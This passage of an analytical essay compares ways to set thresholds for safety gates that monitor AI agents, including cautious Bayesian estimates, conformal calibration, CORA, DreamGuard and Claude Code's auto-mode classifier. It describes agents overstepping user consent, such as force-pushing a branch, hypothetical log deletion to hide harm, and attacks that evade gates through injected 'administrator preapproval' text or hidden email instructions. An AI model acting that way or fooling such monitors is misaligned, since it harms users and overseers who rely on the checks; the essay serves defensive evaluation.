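Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but it then finished only about one task in ten. With a warning at the same threshold, it finished nearly half, but more runs were unsafe. An operator can choose between the rows by comparing expected costs. If an unsafe run is as bad as one or two unfinished tasks, warning the agent has the lowest expected cost. If it is worse than about four, stopping at 0.9 does. An operator might choose the warning for an agent that is heating milk, and stopping for one that could start a house fire. A prose gate tested at only one setting doesn't give the operator this choice.

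The method has two weaknesses as a source of probabilities. First, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the chain's estimates will be biased if the predicates omit something important, such as a delayed effect of an earlier action. An expert would have to think in advance of things like the lighting tool in the JANUS example, which was set up earlier and broken by a new graphics driver. Second, the chains are based on few recordings. Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving chains would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for a 95% guarantee that the monitored probability is within 10 percentage points of the truth. That margin is 200 times the 0.05% threshold derived above. ProbGuard can distinguish a 5% risk from a 50% risk, but an expensive harm requires much finer distinctions.

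### When several theories fit the evidence

ProbGuard relies on one model of how the agent behaves, but often several models fit the records and predict different next actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their harm probabilities amounts to a vote, which can hide the danger if the member who is right is in the minority.

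The Bayesian version of the committee weights each theory by its posterior probability, which is proportional to how plausible the theory was beforehand (its prior) multiplied by how well it predicted the data. Suppose three theories remain, with these weights and these predictions for one action.

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is routine | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
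| The action sometimes fails | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| The action destroys shared data | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The products add up to an average harm probability of 5.07%. A gate with a 10% threshold would therefore allow the action, even though the action may have a 90% chance of doing harm. A gate that used only the most probable theory would calculate a risk of 0.1%.

Bengio and colleagues instead look for a theory that is both plausible and cautious. In the simplest version, the gate finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. Here that is the third theory, so the estimate is 0.9 and the gate blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that once the gate has seen enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the harm probability under the true theory. This holds because the true theory generated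 the data, so its posterior eventually dominates the others. But the proof requires independent observations drawn from a fixed source, and an agent's observations meet neither condition because each action changes what the agent sees next.

The second version drops that requirement. The gate ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it has kept. In the example, the gate always keeps the first theory, which alone gives an estimate of 0.001. If α is at most about 0.26 (0.25/0.95), it also keeps the second, and the estimate rises to 0.02. If α is at most 0.05, it keeps the third as well, and the estimate rises to 0.9.

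By the theorem, an operator who wants the estimate to be high enough at every step with probability at least 1 − δ must set α below δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If the three theories started out equally likely and the operator wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. The third theory is then kept, and the gate blocks the action. To discard the third theory, the operator would have to accept a confidence below 85%.

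Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound, the largest product in the table divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. Here that is 0.045/0.0167, or 2.7, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that the bound can be greater than 1.

A gate's purpose determines whether it should use the cautious estimate or the average. If the posteriors are right, the average is the correct number to multiply by L, and using any other number raises the expected cost. Suppose that a needless block costs $500 and a harm $2,000. With the average, allowing the action has an expected cost of about $101 and blocking it about $475, so the gate should allow it. The cautious estimate puts the expected cost of allowing it at $1,800, so the gate blocks it. Using the cautious estimate causes more false alarms but gives the operator a guarantee about the true theory.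 That guarantee is worth more when the loss is too large to average out over many cases, or when nobody has that much trust in the posteriors.

In the paper's experiment, enforcing the guarantee substantially reduced the agent's reward. The agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards and learned from the rewards it received. If any reward exceeded a limit, the system "exploded" and the episode ended, so seeking reward conflicted with staying safe. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps. The paper compared the cautious gates with one that averaged over theories and one that was given the true theory, running 10,000 episodes for each gate.

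With a low α, the cautious gate rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. It also usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true harm probability was 0.5. At intermediate values, it performed much like averaging, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse, so the experiment gives no practical reason to prefer it. The experiment does show how risks accumulate, since even the cheating gate let the agent die often when it allowed actions with a harm probability of up to 0.1. Bengio and colleagues point out that a risk of 0.1 at each of 25 steps means a 93% chance of death over the episode.

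The conditions of the theorem are harder to meet outside such a toy problem. The true theory must be among those the gate considers, and α depends on the true theory's prior, which nobody can know without knowing which theory is true. The experiment had 1,024 candidate theories, and the computer could update all of them. For an agent on a company's servers, a complete theory would have to cover the software, the files and the people who use them. Bengio and colleagues list estimating posteriors efficiently and finding the cautious theory while the agent waits as open problems. They suggest training neural networks to approximate both, but the theorem doesn't cover the errors such networks make, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. For now, the result is best taken as a design principle that a gate should consider the worst plausible forecast as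 well as the average one. A gate could do this crudely by getting a harm probability from each of several models and taking the highest into account, though no theorem would then support the result.

### Measuring the rise in risk

Bengio is also scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing a predictor called Scientist AI to guard other AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Developers would train the predictor to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and would never reward it for the consequences of its answers. This is meant to remove any incentive to distort its estimates. As of November 2026, Scientist AI was still in development, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

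The guardrail around the predictor asks how much an output would add to the risk. Designers first specify a harmful event H. The predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases a given answer, *p*₁, and the probability if the system abstains, *p*₀. The guardrail withholds the answer if

logit(*p*₁) − logit(*p*₀) ≥ α, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This threshold α is unrelated to the fraction in the 2024 paper. Since *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of harm, the rule limits the factor by which an answer may multiply those odds. The same test can apply to an agent's actions, with a safe default action in place of abstaining.

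Raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the odds, which adds about 0.69 to their logarithm. The same increase in log-odds takes a probability of 30% to about 46%. LawZero's rule treats the two rises as equal, but if the harm costs $2,000, the first adds $2 to the expected cost and the second adds about $324. If a needless block costs $10, an expected-cost gate would allow the first action and block the second.

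The log-odds rule makes most sense for harms so severe that nobody wants to put a number on how bad they are. If an action raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in a thousand, the odds go up a thousandfold and the guardrail reacts strongly. A gate that blocked only above an absolute probability of 1% would let the action through. The rule works poorly for ordinary work, where a tenfold rise in a negligible risk is still negligible. Bengio and colleagues treat all probabilities below a small floor as equal to the floor, mainly to avoid infinite values. This also makes the guardrail ignore changes that stay below the floor, so the choice of floor matters as much as that of α.

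Comparing an action with abstention keeps a danger that was already there from counting against the action. An expected-cost gate can do the same by using only the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀ to calculate the expected cost. But the comparison works only if abstaining is safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that it is and say that other cases need a separate analysis. For example, an agent that has moved half of a database to a new server may do more damage by stopping than by continuing.

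Here too, limiting each release doesn't limit the total. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds would grow by a factor of about 22,000, enough to raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment. They say designers must assume or check that the guardrail stays within this limit, because the rule for single answers doesn't guarantee it. One option they mention is to treat the total as a risk budget and divide it among the releases.

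The main theorem in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) bounds the probability that training produces a predictor which, behind its guardrail, would raise the risk of H by more than the permitted amount. The bound is how common such predictors are at the start multiplied by how much training could favour them, and the paper says that neither can be computed directly in practice. The paper also states that the argument covers only the danger of the predictor developing goals of its own, not deliberate misuse or honest one-off mistakes. An honest mistake is the most likely way for a gate to misjudge a branch deletion, so the theorem is little help in deciding whether to trust the gate's probability for that action.

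### Who defines the harm, and who prices it

An expert chooses the harmful event in ProbGuard, and the designers choose it in LawZero's system. Bengio and colleagues call this a moral choice that people should make, and say they have not solved the problem of making it well. A gate that forecasts only file loss would give a low probability for a message that humiliates a colleague, while a prose forecast could still mention that harm.

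A broader event, such as "someone suffers a loss they did not agree to", covers nearly every harm, but people may disagree about whether it has happened, and then nobody can check the forecasts against outcomes. LawZero addresses this by letting the predictor consider several interpretations of the event, so that a dangerous interpretation raises the estimated risk. This helps with ambiguous wording, but not with harms that no interpretation covers.

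Records of harm can also mislead a forecaster. The 2024 paper points out that the theories "harm occurs" and "harm gets recorded" predict the same data as long as the recording works. No amount of such data favours the first theory over the second. An agent that deletes the logs along with the files could then look safe to a gate that has learned to predict recorded harm. The cautious gate offers some protection if it keeps both theories and the "harm occurs" theory counts tampering with the records as a harm in itself.

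The price L raises a different problem, because the person who sets it often does not bear the loss. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) gives an example from content moderation, where a system decides whether to trust a language model's verdict or send the post to a person. The paper prices human review at the reviewers' hourly rate, and a missed error at the business the company would lose when dissatisfied customers left. On that basis, harm to someone who is not a customer costs nothing. Likewise, a user who sets L may set it too low if the user bears the delays but colleagues lose the branches.

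Defenders of expected costs can reply that every gate puts a dollar value on harm, and that with theirs the value is explicit. Colleagues can dispute a figure of $4,000 more easily than a model's sense that something is "high risk". The figure also need not be exact. If L in the first example were $200 or $20,000 instead of $2,000, the threshold would be about 0.5% or 0.005% instead of 0.05%. The verdict would change only for actions whose probability of harm lies between the old and new thresholds, and the branch deletion, at 15%, is far above all three. The reply is weaker for harms such as a leak of medical records, where reasonable dollar values could differ by a factor of a thousand.

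The method works least well for catastrophic losses. As L grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and an infinite L would make the gate block any action with any chance of harm. A finite L is also a problem, because expected cost treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 million as equal to a certain loss of $2,000, even though the first is worse for a company that would be bankrupted by losing $2 million. A cap on the probability of ruin, whatever the action's benefits, suits such a company better. Both of Bengio's designs limit probabilities without putting a price on the harm.

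A price or a cap helps only if someone can check the probabilities at that scale. If a harm costs $1 billion and a needless block costs $1, the threshold for blocking is a probability of about one in a billion. To show with 95% confidence that actions rated at that probability cause harm no more often than rated, an operator would need a record of about three billion of them, all harmless. For a rating of 0.05%, the same test takes about 6,000 harmless actions, which a busy agent could provide.

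A fixed rule may therefore work better than a calculation for rare and irreversible harms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and reserves human review for actions that are irreversible, high-impact, novel or uncertain. This rule doesn't require an estimate of L, but it depends on the reviewer noticing the danger. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harms leaves 86.4% of the expected loss.

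## Setting the threshold from recorded outcomes

An expected-cost gate needs harm probabilities that are accurate to a fraction of a percent. A less demanding method works with any score that tends to be higher for harmful actions. The operator scores past actions that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and sets the threshold according to how many of the harmful ones would have got through. The scale of the score doesn't matter, so the invented forecaster with the inflated numbers would work as well here as the calibrated original.

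*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives theoretical support for this. If a score ranks actions by how strongly the evidence available to the gate points to a violation, then for any miss rate the operator will tolerate, a threshold on that score gives the lowest false-alarm rate that any rule using the same evidence can achieve. Calibrating the score would only help the operator find the threshold with the lowest expected loss, not improve the trade-off between misses and false alarms. An operator who can't calculate expected loss can choose a tolerable error rate instead.

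### A threshold from ten cases

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses labelled cases to set a threshold that keeps an average error rate under a chosen limit. Simply choosing the highest threshold that lets few enough harmful actions through on those cases would partly fit the threshold to the accidents of the sample, so it would tend to let more harm through on new cases. The method corrects for this by adding one imaginary error to the count.

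Let *n* be the number of labelled actions. Let *k*(τ) be the number of harmful ones that score at or below τ, which a gate with threshold τ would have allowed. For a limit α, the operator picks the highest τ for which

(*k*(τ) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Here are ten invented cases, with the corrected rate that results from putting the threshold at each score.

| Score | Label | Harmful actions allowed | Corrected rate |
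|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | harmless | 0 | 9.1% |
| 0.10 | harmless | 0 | 9.1% |
| 0.15 | harmless | 0 | 9.1% |
| 0.22 | harmless | 0 | 9.1% |
| 0.30 | harmful | 1 | 18.2% |
| 0.41 | harmless | 1 | 18.2% |
| 0.55 | harmless | 1 | 18.2% |
| 0.62 | harmful | 2 | 27.3% |
| 0.80 | harmless | 2 | 27.3% |
| 0.93 | harmful | 3 | 36.4% |

With a limit of 20%, the threshold is 0.55, and the gate would have allowed seven of the ten actions, one of them harmful. With a limit of 10%, the threshold drops to 0.22, and the gate would have allowed only four. With a limit of 5%, the gate has to block everything. No threshold qualifies, because even a gate that allowed no harmful actions has a corrected rate of 1/11, or about 9%.

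The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the ten old cases and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. If the operator knew all eleven labels, they could set the threshold so that at most 20% of the eleven cases were harmful and allowed. The new case is equally likely to be any of the eleven, so the probability that it is harmful and allowed would be at most 20%. The operator doesn't actually know the new case's label, but counting that case as harmful and allowed can only make the threshold stricter.

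The limit holds even if the score is poor or isn't a probability, but a poor score makes the gate block more harmless actions. The argument works only if raising the threshold never reduces the error. The number of harmful actions allowed meets this condition, but the harmful share of the actions that run does not, because a higher threshold can let through more harmless actions and lower that share.

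When the assumptions hold, the method is accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on software that outlines polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of each polyp missed. They used 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold, and the average share missed was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

### CORA's number and its written diagnosis

CORA, a gate for phone agents built by Feng and colleagues, sets its threshold this way. Its Guardian model, which scores each proposed action, is a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) with an added layer that outputs one number. Feng and colleagues chose a number because written rationales "can be poorly calibrated". They trained the Guardian on only 1,588 examples.

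The Guardian reads the user's goal, the screen, the recent steps and the proposed action. The goal stays fixed once the user has clarified it, and the software presents any text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction. This setup improves the ranking, which permits a looser threshold. On a pool of 1,075 held-out steps with a limit of 5%, the conformal threshold was 0.952 with the fixed goal and 0.378 without it.

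An action that scores above the threshold goes to a second model, the Diagnostician, which explains the danger and recommends a response. Feng and colleagues trained the Diagnostician on 502 examples. When a user asked an agent to give anyone with the link edit access to a document called "password", CORA aborted the action. It prompted the user to confirm when an agent was about to make a one-tap purchase in an app store.

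### Why 0.952 is not a probability

Because harmful actions are rare, a model can do well in ordinary training by giving almost everything a low score. Feng and colleagues counter this by giving each harmful example three times the weight of a harmless one. If the true probability of harm is *p* and the weight is *w*, the expected training penalty for a score *s* is

−*wp* ln *s* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*),

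which is lowest at

*s* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

With a weight of 10, an action with a true 1% chance of harm gets a score of 0.1/1.09, or about 9%. With CORA's weight of 3, it gets about 3%.

CORA's training data inflate the score much more than the weight does, because about half of the Guardian's examples were harmful. If 1% of actions in ordinary use are harmful, that sampling multiplies the odds of harm by 99, and the weight triples them again. An ideal model trained this way would give a score of 0.75 to an action with a 1% chance of harm. A score of 0.952 would correspond to a true chance of about 6%. An operator who read the threshold as a probability would think the gate was allowing actions that were almost certain to do harm.

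The inflation doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't harm a conformal threshold, but it would make an expected-cost calculation wrong. Reversing the formula should in theory recover the probability, but experience in medicine, where rare outcomes pose the same problem, is discouraging. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites simulations in which models trained on rebalanced data overestimated risk, and standard recalibration could not fully correct them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports a study of 1,566 prediction models on four health databases, which found that rebalancing generally did not improve the ranking of patients. The review recommends moving the threshold instead, which has the same effect on the errors without changing the probabilities. A developer who may later want probabilities should therefore train without the weight.

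### CORA's results

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 phone tasks designed to contain harmful steps. The table compares CORA with AutoGLM, the agent it guarded. The terms in quotation marks are the paper's names for the measures.

| Measure | AutoGLM alone | With CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful steps executed, as a share of all steps | 3.58% | 4.37% |
| Harmful steps executed, as a share of executed steps | 6.42% | 5.34% |
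| Steps executed ("goal achievement") | 44.44% | 79.80% |
| Correct response to harmful steps ("intervention F1") | 39.56% | 85.29% |
| Steps sent to the Diagnostician ("over-intervention") | 1.58% | 19.23% |

The two large gains are in measures with misleading names. "Goal achievement" is only the share of steps that ran, so an agent that kept repeating steps without making progress could score 100%. "Intervention F1" measures whether the final decision on each harmful step matched the response assigned to that type of harm. It leaves out harmless steps, so stopping one doesn't lower the score.

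The guarded agent did worse than the unguarded one (4.37% against 3.58%) on the measure that conformal risk control is meant to limit. It also executed many more steps, and a smaller share of those were harmful. The comparison of these shares may be unreliable, because some of the paper's figures contradict its definitions. The harmful share of executed steps can't be lower than the harmful share of all steps, but for GPT-5 the paper reports 0.34% of executed steps and 0.40% of all steps.

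Evidence on false alarms is just as mixed. On 150 harmless tasks written under the same protocol, CORA sent only 0.42% of steps to the Diagnostician. On MobileRisk, another group's benchmark, it caught 76.47% of the risky cases and flagged 53.92% of the harmless ones. At the MobileRisk rates, if 1% of actions were harmful, CORA would raise about 70 false alarms for every harm it caught.

In the test on 1,075 held-out steps, the Guardian and its threshold let 89.95% run. Harmful steps that ran made up 2.42% of all steps, well within the 5% limit. Hand-picked thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 also stayed within the limit, so the conformal method's contribution was to give a reason for choosing 0.952, which led to slightly fewer interruptions.

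Feng and colleagues then replaced the Diagnostician with fixed rules. The share of steps that were harmful and ran rose above 8% at every threshold, and they conclude that staying within the limit requires judgement of the context. However, the original Diagnostician, which writes a diagnosis, also exceeded the limit at the conformal threshold, where the share was 5.67%. Both versions had a higher share than the 2.42% in the threshold test, probably because the second stage can release an action that the threshold has stopped. If the two tests used the same steps and scores, the threshold stopped 108 steps and the original Diagnostician released 36 of them, about 35 of which were harmful. The conformal guarantee covers only the threshold, so it no longer holds if a later component can overrule a block.

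### What the limit leaves out

Feng and colleagues describe a limit of 1% as meaning that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula gives a weaker guarantee because it divides by all proposed actions, including those the gate stops. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the gate lets only 200 run, 10 of them harmful, the harmful actions are 1% of those proposed, which meets the limit, but 5% of those that ran.

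The denominator matters even more when harm is rare. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 actions were harmful, so a gate that allowed everything would meet a limit of 1%. To promise that the gate stops nine in ten of those harmful actions, the operator would have to set the limit at 0.1%.

Other methods limit more useful quantities. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) controls errors among the cases a system acts on, which for a gate would be the actions it lets run. Ray calibrates on harmful cases only, which limits the miss rate. That limit means the same thing whether 1% or 50% of actions are harmful.

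An average over all actions can also hide harm concentrated in one place. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, give the example of an agent that reads an invoice from an email containing hidden instructions. The email may supply the amount but must not change the account that receives the money. On one benchmark, a gate with a 10% limit across all the fields in a tool call kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every attacked "target" field (the kind that determines where money or a message goes).

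If a kind of field makes up a share *r* of all fields, a limit of α on the average violation rate allows a rate of up to α/*r* in that kind. Target fields made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% limit allowed violations in up to about 8% of them. Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of field. With a 2% limit, this kept violations in target fields at or below 0.3% for all six models. They estimated from recorded runs that this reduced task success from 35.1% to 25.2% when the gate restored altered fields to trusted values, and to 9.9% when it rejected the whole call.

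Finally, the limit applies only to harm that annotators labelled as such. Annotators for CORA's benchmark had to label each step from that step alone, so a change to the system's Python version that breaks other software a week later could count as harmless. A threshold calibrated on such labels gives no protection against delayed harm, and catching delayed harm was the main reason for predicting consequences in words.

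### Limiting false alarms instead

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses past cases to limit the opposite error. Its gate has a world model but writes no prose. A frozen language model turns each step into a list of numbers, which a small network uses to update a fixed-size summary of the run. The network predicts the summary's next state and produces one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

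Lin and colleagues set their thresholds using only safe runs. They take the highest score from each run and sort these maximum scores from lowest to highest. For *n* runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With ten safe runs and α at 20%, that is the ninth-lowest score. Because the method uses each run's maximum, α limits the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a safe run. But the calculation includes no unsafe runs, so this limit would hold even if the score missed every harm.

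The model was trained and the thresholds were set on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of risks that build up over several steps. The same thresholds were then used on three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The SafetyDrift result is strong but rests on few cases. Every gate tested on that benchmark caught a multiple of 1/27 of the unsafe runs and flagged a multiple of 1/27 of the safe ones. This suggests that the 3.7% false-alarm rate was one false alarm in 27 safe runs, so the true rate could be as high as 16%. False alarms were about three to eight times as common on the other benchmarks.

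Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard alongside a working agent on 100 cases. It raised the safety rate on the 48 unsafe cases from 18.75% to 72.92%. The utility rate on the 52 harmless cases fell from 94.23% to 90.38%, a loss of two cases. This is strong evidence that a gate can work without prose or calibrated probabilities. It gives little support to the conformal limit, though, because α was 0.6, which allows false alarms in up to 60% of safe runs.

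### How many cases a rare harm demands

Conformal risk control adds one imaginary error to the recorded ones, so the smallest limit that *n* cases can support is 1/(*n* + 1). A limit of 1% needs at least 99 labelled cases, and a limit of 0.05%, the break-even probability in the earlier cost example, needs at least 1,999. With fewer cases, the gate has to block every action.

These minimums limit the error only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is over both the new case and the calibration data, but an operator has just one set of calibration data and may be unlucky with it. With 99 cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold has to be just below the score of the lowest-scoring harmful case. If harmful actions are more common than *x*, the chance that such a threshold lets through more than a share *x* of harm is (1 − *x*)^99, which is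 37% for a share of 1% and 5% for a share of 3%.

A guarantee that holds with 95% confidence is stronger and takes about three times as many cases. If *n* trials produce no harm, the highest harm rate *p* compatible with that record at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers records that contain some harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to harmful outputs.

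| Limit | Cases needed for the average guarantee | Cases without a missed harm needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 |

For a limit on the miss rate, all of these cases must be harmful. If 1% of actions are harmful, finding 99 harmful ones takes about 9,900 labelled actions. Rahman and colleagues ran into this problem with fields that hold passwords and other credentials. They had only about 91 examples across all six models, enough for a limit of about 3% but not the 1% they wanted.

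Ray shows that a gate can end up blocking everything when there are too few harmful cases to set its threshold. In the test, 23 models scored 35 malicious instructions and 97 legitimate ones, with half the data used to set each threshold. When the limit on missed malicious instructions was 5%, every model's threshold blocked everything, because 17 or 18 harmful cases can't support a limit that low. With a limit of 10%, one of the better models (Gemma-2-9B) missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones. Its scores ranked a malicious instruction above a legitimate one about 81% of the time, a figure many developers would advertise but far too low for a usable gate here.

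Researchers have found partial ways around the shortage. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) covers questions that a model answers harmfully only once in 10,000 or more attempts. The method samples from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This takes about 5% of the samples needed for direct counting. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst cases in a small test to predict behavior across up to a thousand times as many queries. Both methods estimate what a model will output, but whether a deletion destroys somebody's work also depends on the server and its users, and sampling the model more often gives no information about them.

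An operator can also invent harmful cases, as OpenAI did when testing its reviewer for Codex. This provides enough cases but weakens the assumption that they are exchangeable with real ones, because invented attacks and mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

Exchangeability fails whenever the software, the tasks or the agent changes. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) measured the effect on a system that checks steps of mathematical reasoning, with a 5% limit on errors. When the threshold was set on arithmetic problems and the system then checked word problems, the error rate was 14.8%. When the two were swapped, it was 5.1%, so an operator who knew only that the problems had changed couldn't have predicted how much the error rate would rise.

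Feng and colleagues propose reweighting the calibration cases when the mix of apps people use changes. If banking apps made up 5% of the calibration cases and make up 20% of current use, each banking case counts four times. This works only for differences that the operator can observe and that already appear in the records. An app released last week, for example, has no cases to reweight. Feng and colleagues don't claim that the weighting restores the full guarantee.

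The steps of a run also depend on one another. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that applying a conformal threshold separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run, and that the agent's actions change the situations it meets later. *ToolChain-CRC* avoids this problem by treating a complete run as one case, so that steps within it may depend on one another in any way. But 1,999 cases then means 1,999 complete runs. Ray instead divides the limit among the steps. A 5% limit on a run of 50 steps becomes 0.1% per step, which requires at least 999 harmful cases.

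An operator has to test a threshold with the gate running, even if that threshold performed well on recorded actions, because the gate itself also changes what the agent does. After a block, one agent may stop while another tries a different harmful action, and the operator can't tell which will happen from records of runs without a gate. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a gate that had stopped 12% of calls in a larger test. An attack succeeded only without the gate in 29 tasks, and only with it in 22. A much stricter gate, which had stopped 78% of calls, did better, with counts of 34 and 5, but in the larger test it reduced the agent's task success from 25.4% to 18.0%.

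Other agents can unintentionally make a threshold unreliable. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated a model, working alone, to produce answer sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. When the model first read unanimous wrong answers from other models, that rate fell to 74%. The same could happen to a gate that reads messages between agents.

Attackers will look for such changes. Ray added a short note about "administrator preapproval" to the text that the scoring models read, without altering the instruction. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested. Rahman and colleagues' separate thresholds still worked against an attacker who picked the least detectable of several successful prompts. But their score relies on detecting text copied from an untrusted source, so it was nearly useless against attacks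 that avoided such copying. Recalibrating on those attacks brought violations back below 0.1%, but the system then altered or blocked 84% of harmless fields.

An operator could also allow for attacks in advance by lowering the limit by the largest increase in the miss rate an attacker could cause. If that increase equals or exceeds the limit, nothing is left to calibrate to. The method needs a proven maximum, but Ray's measured attacks show only that the increase can be at least 20 to 60 points for most of the models.

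## The case for categories and rules, and the criticism of risk matrices

A gate can also work from written rules and a few categories, without estimating probabilities or collecting thousands of labelled cases. An operator writes down which actions are forbidden, and a program or language model decides whether a proposed action matches. The operator can enforce a rule the day they write it, even against a harm that has never occurred.

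Rules are also easy to audit. When Claude Code blocks a command, it shows the user the name of the rule the command broke, such as "Data Exfiltration" (sending data somewhere it should not go). The user can look up the full wording and object that the destination belongs to the company. A score of 0.952 is harder to dispute. A yes/no verdict is also quick, because a language model can give it in one word.

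Categories and rules are best suited to fixed prohibitions. A hospital that forbids sending patient records to outside servers wants its gate to block every such transfer, however likely or unlikely that transfer is to do harm. Graded labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" are harder to defend because they rank actions by risk, which depends on the probability and severity of harm, and the people who assign the labels often estimate neither.

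### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, is a deployed gate built on rules. By December, new sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

Many actions run without review by a model. An allowlist names tools that are always allowed because they can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Users can add narrow rules, such as one that lets a code formatter run. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let almost any command skip the review. Edits to files inside the project are also allowed, since the user can check them later through version control.

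Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier. Its prompt contains more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running code from unknown sources, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. A short list of exceptions permits actions such as installing software the project already declares. The classifier checks an action against the block rules, then against the exceptions, and then determines whether the user authorized it. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorized until the user authorizes it.

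The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same text again, but with a final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Anthropic therefore spends compute on reasoning only for flagged actions. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

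### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together. An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help that goes further than the user would approve.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
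| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed harms | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Missed harms | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first has flagged, so it can release those actions but cannot block any that the first allowed. It removed about 810 of 850 false alarms, but it also released five or six of the 52 overeager actions.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 809 false alarms and lets through about one more harm. This lowers the expected cost only if a missed harm costs less than about 780 needless blocks. If one action in 100 is dangerous, the break-even point falls to about 77. At the earlier example's prices of $1 for a needless block and $2,000 for a harm, the first stage alone would be cheaper in both cases. But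 the first stage alone stops one harmless call in twelve, which may annoy people so much that they turn it off, and that would cost much more than $1 per block.

The 17% is nine misses out of 52, which gives a rough 95% interval of 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out harms that nobody noticed, which could be the hardest to catch.

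In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. A more accurate probability of damage would not have prevented that mistake, because the mistake was about what the user had agreed to.

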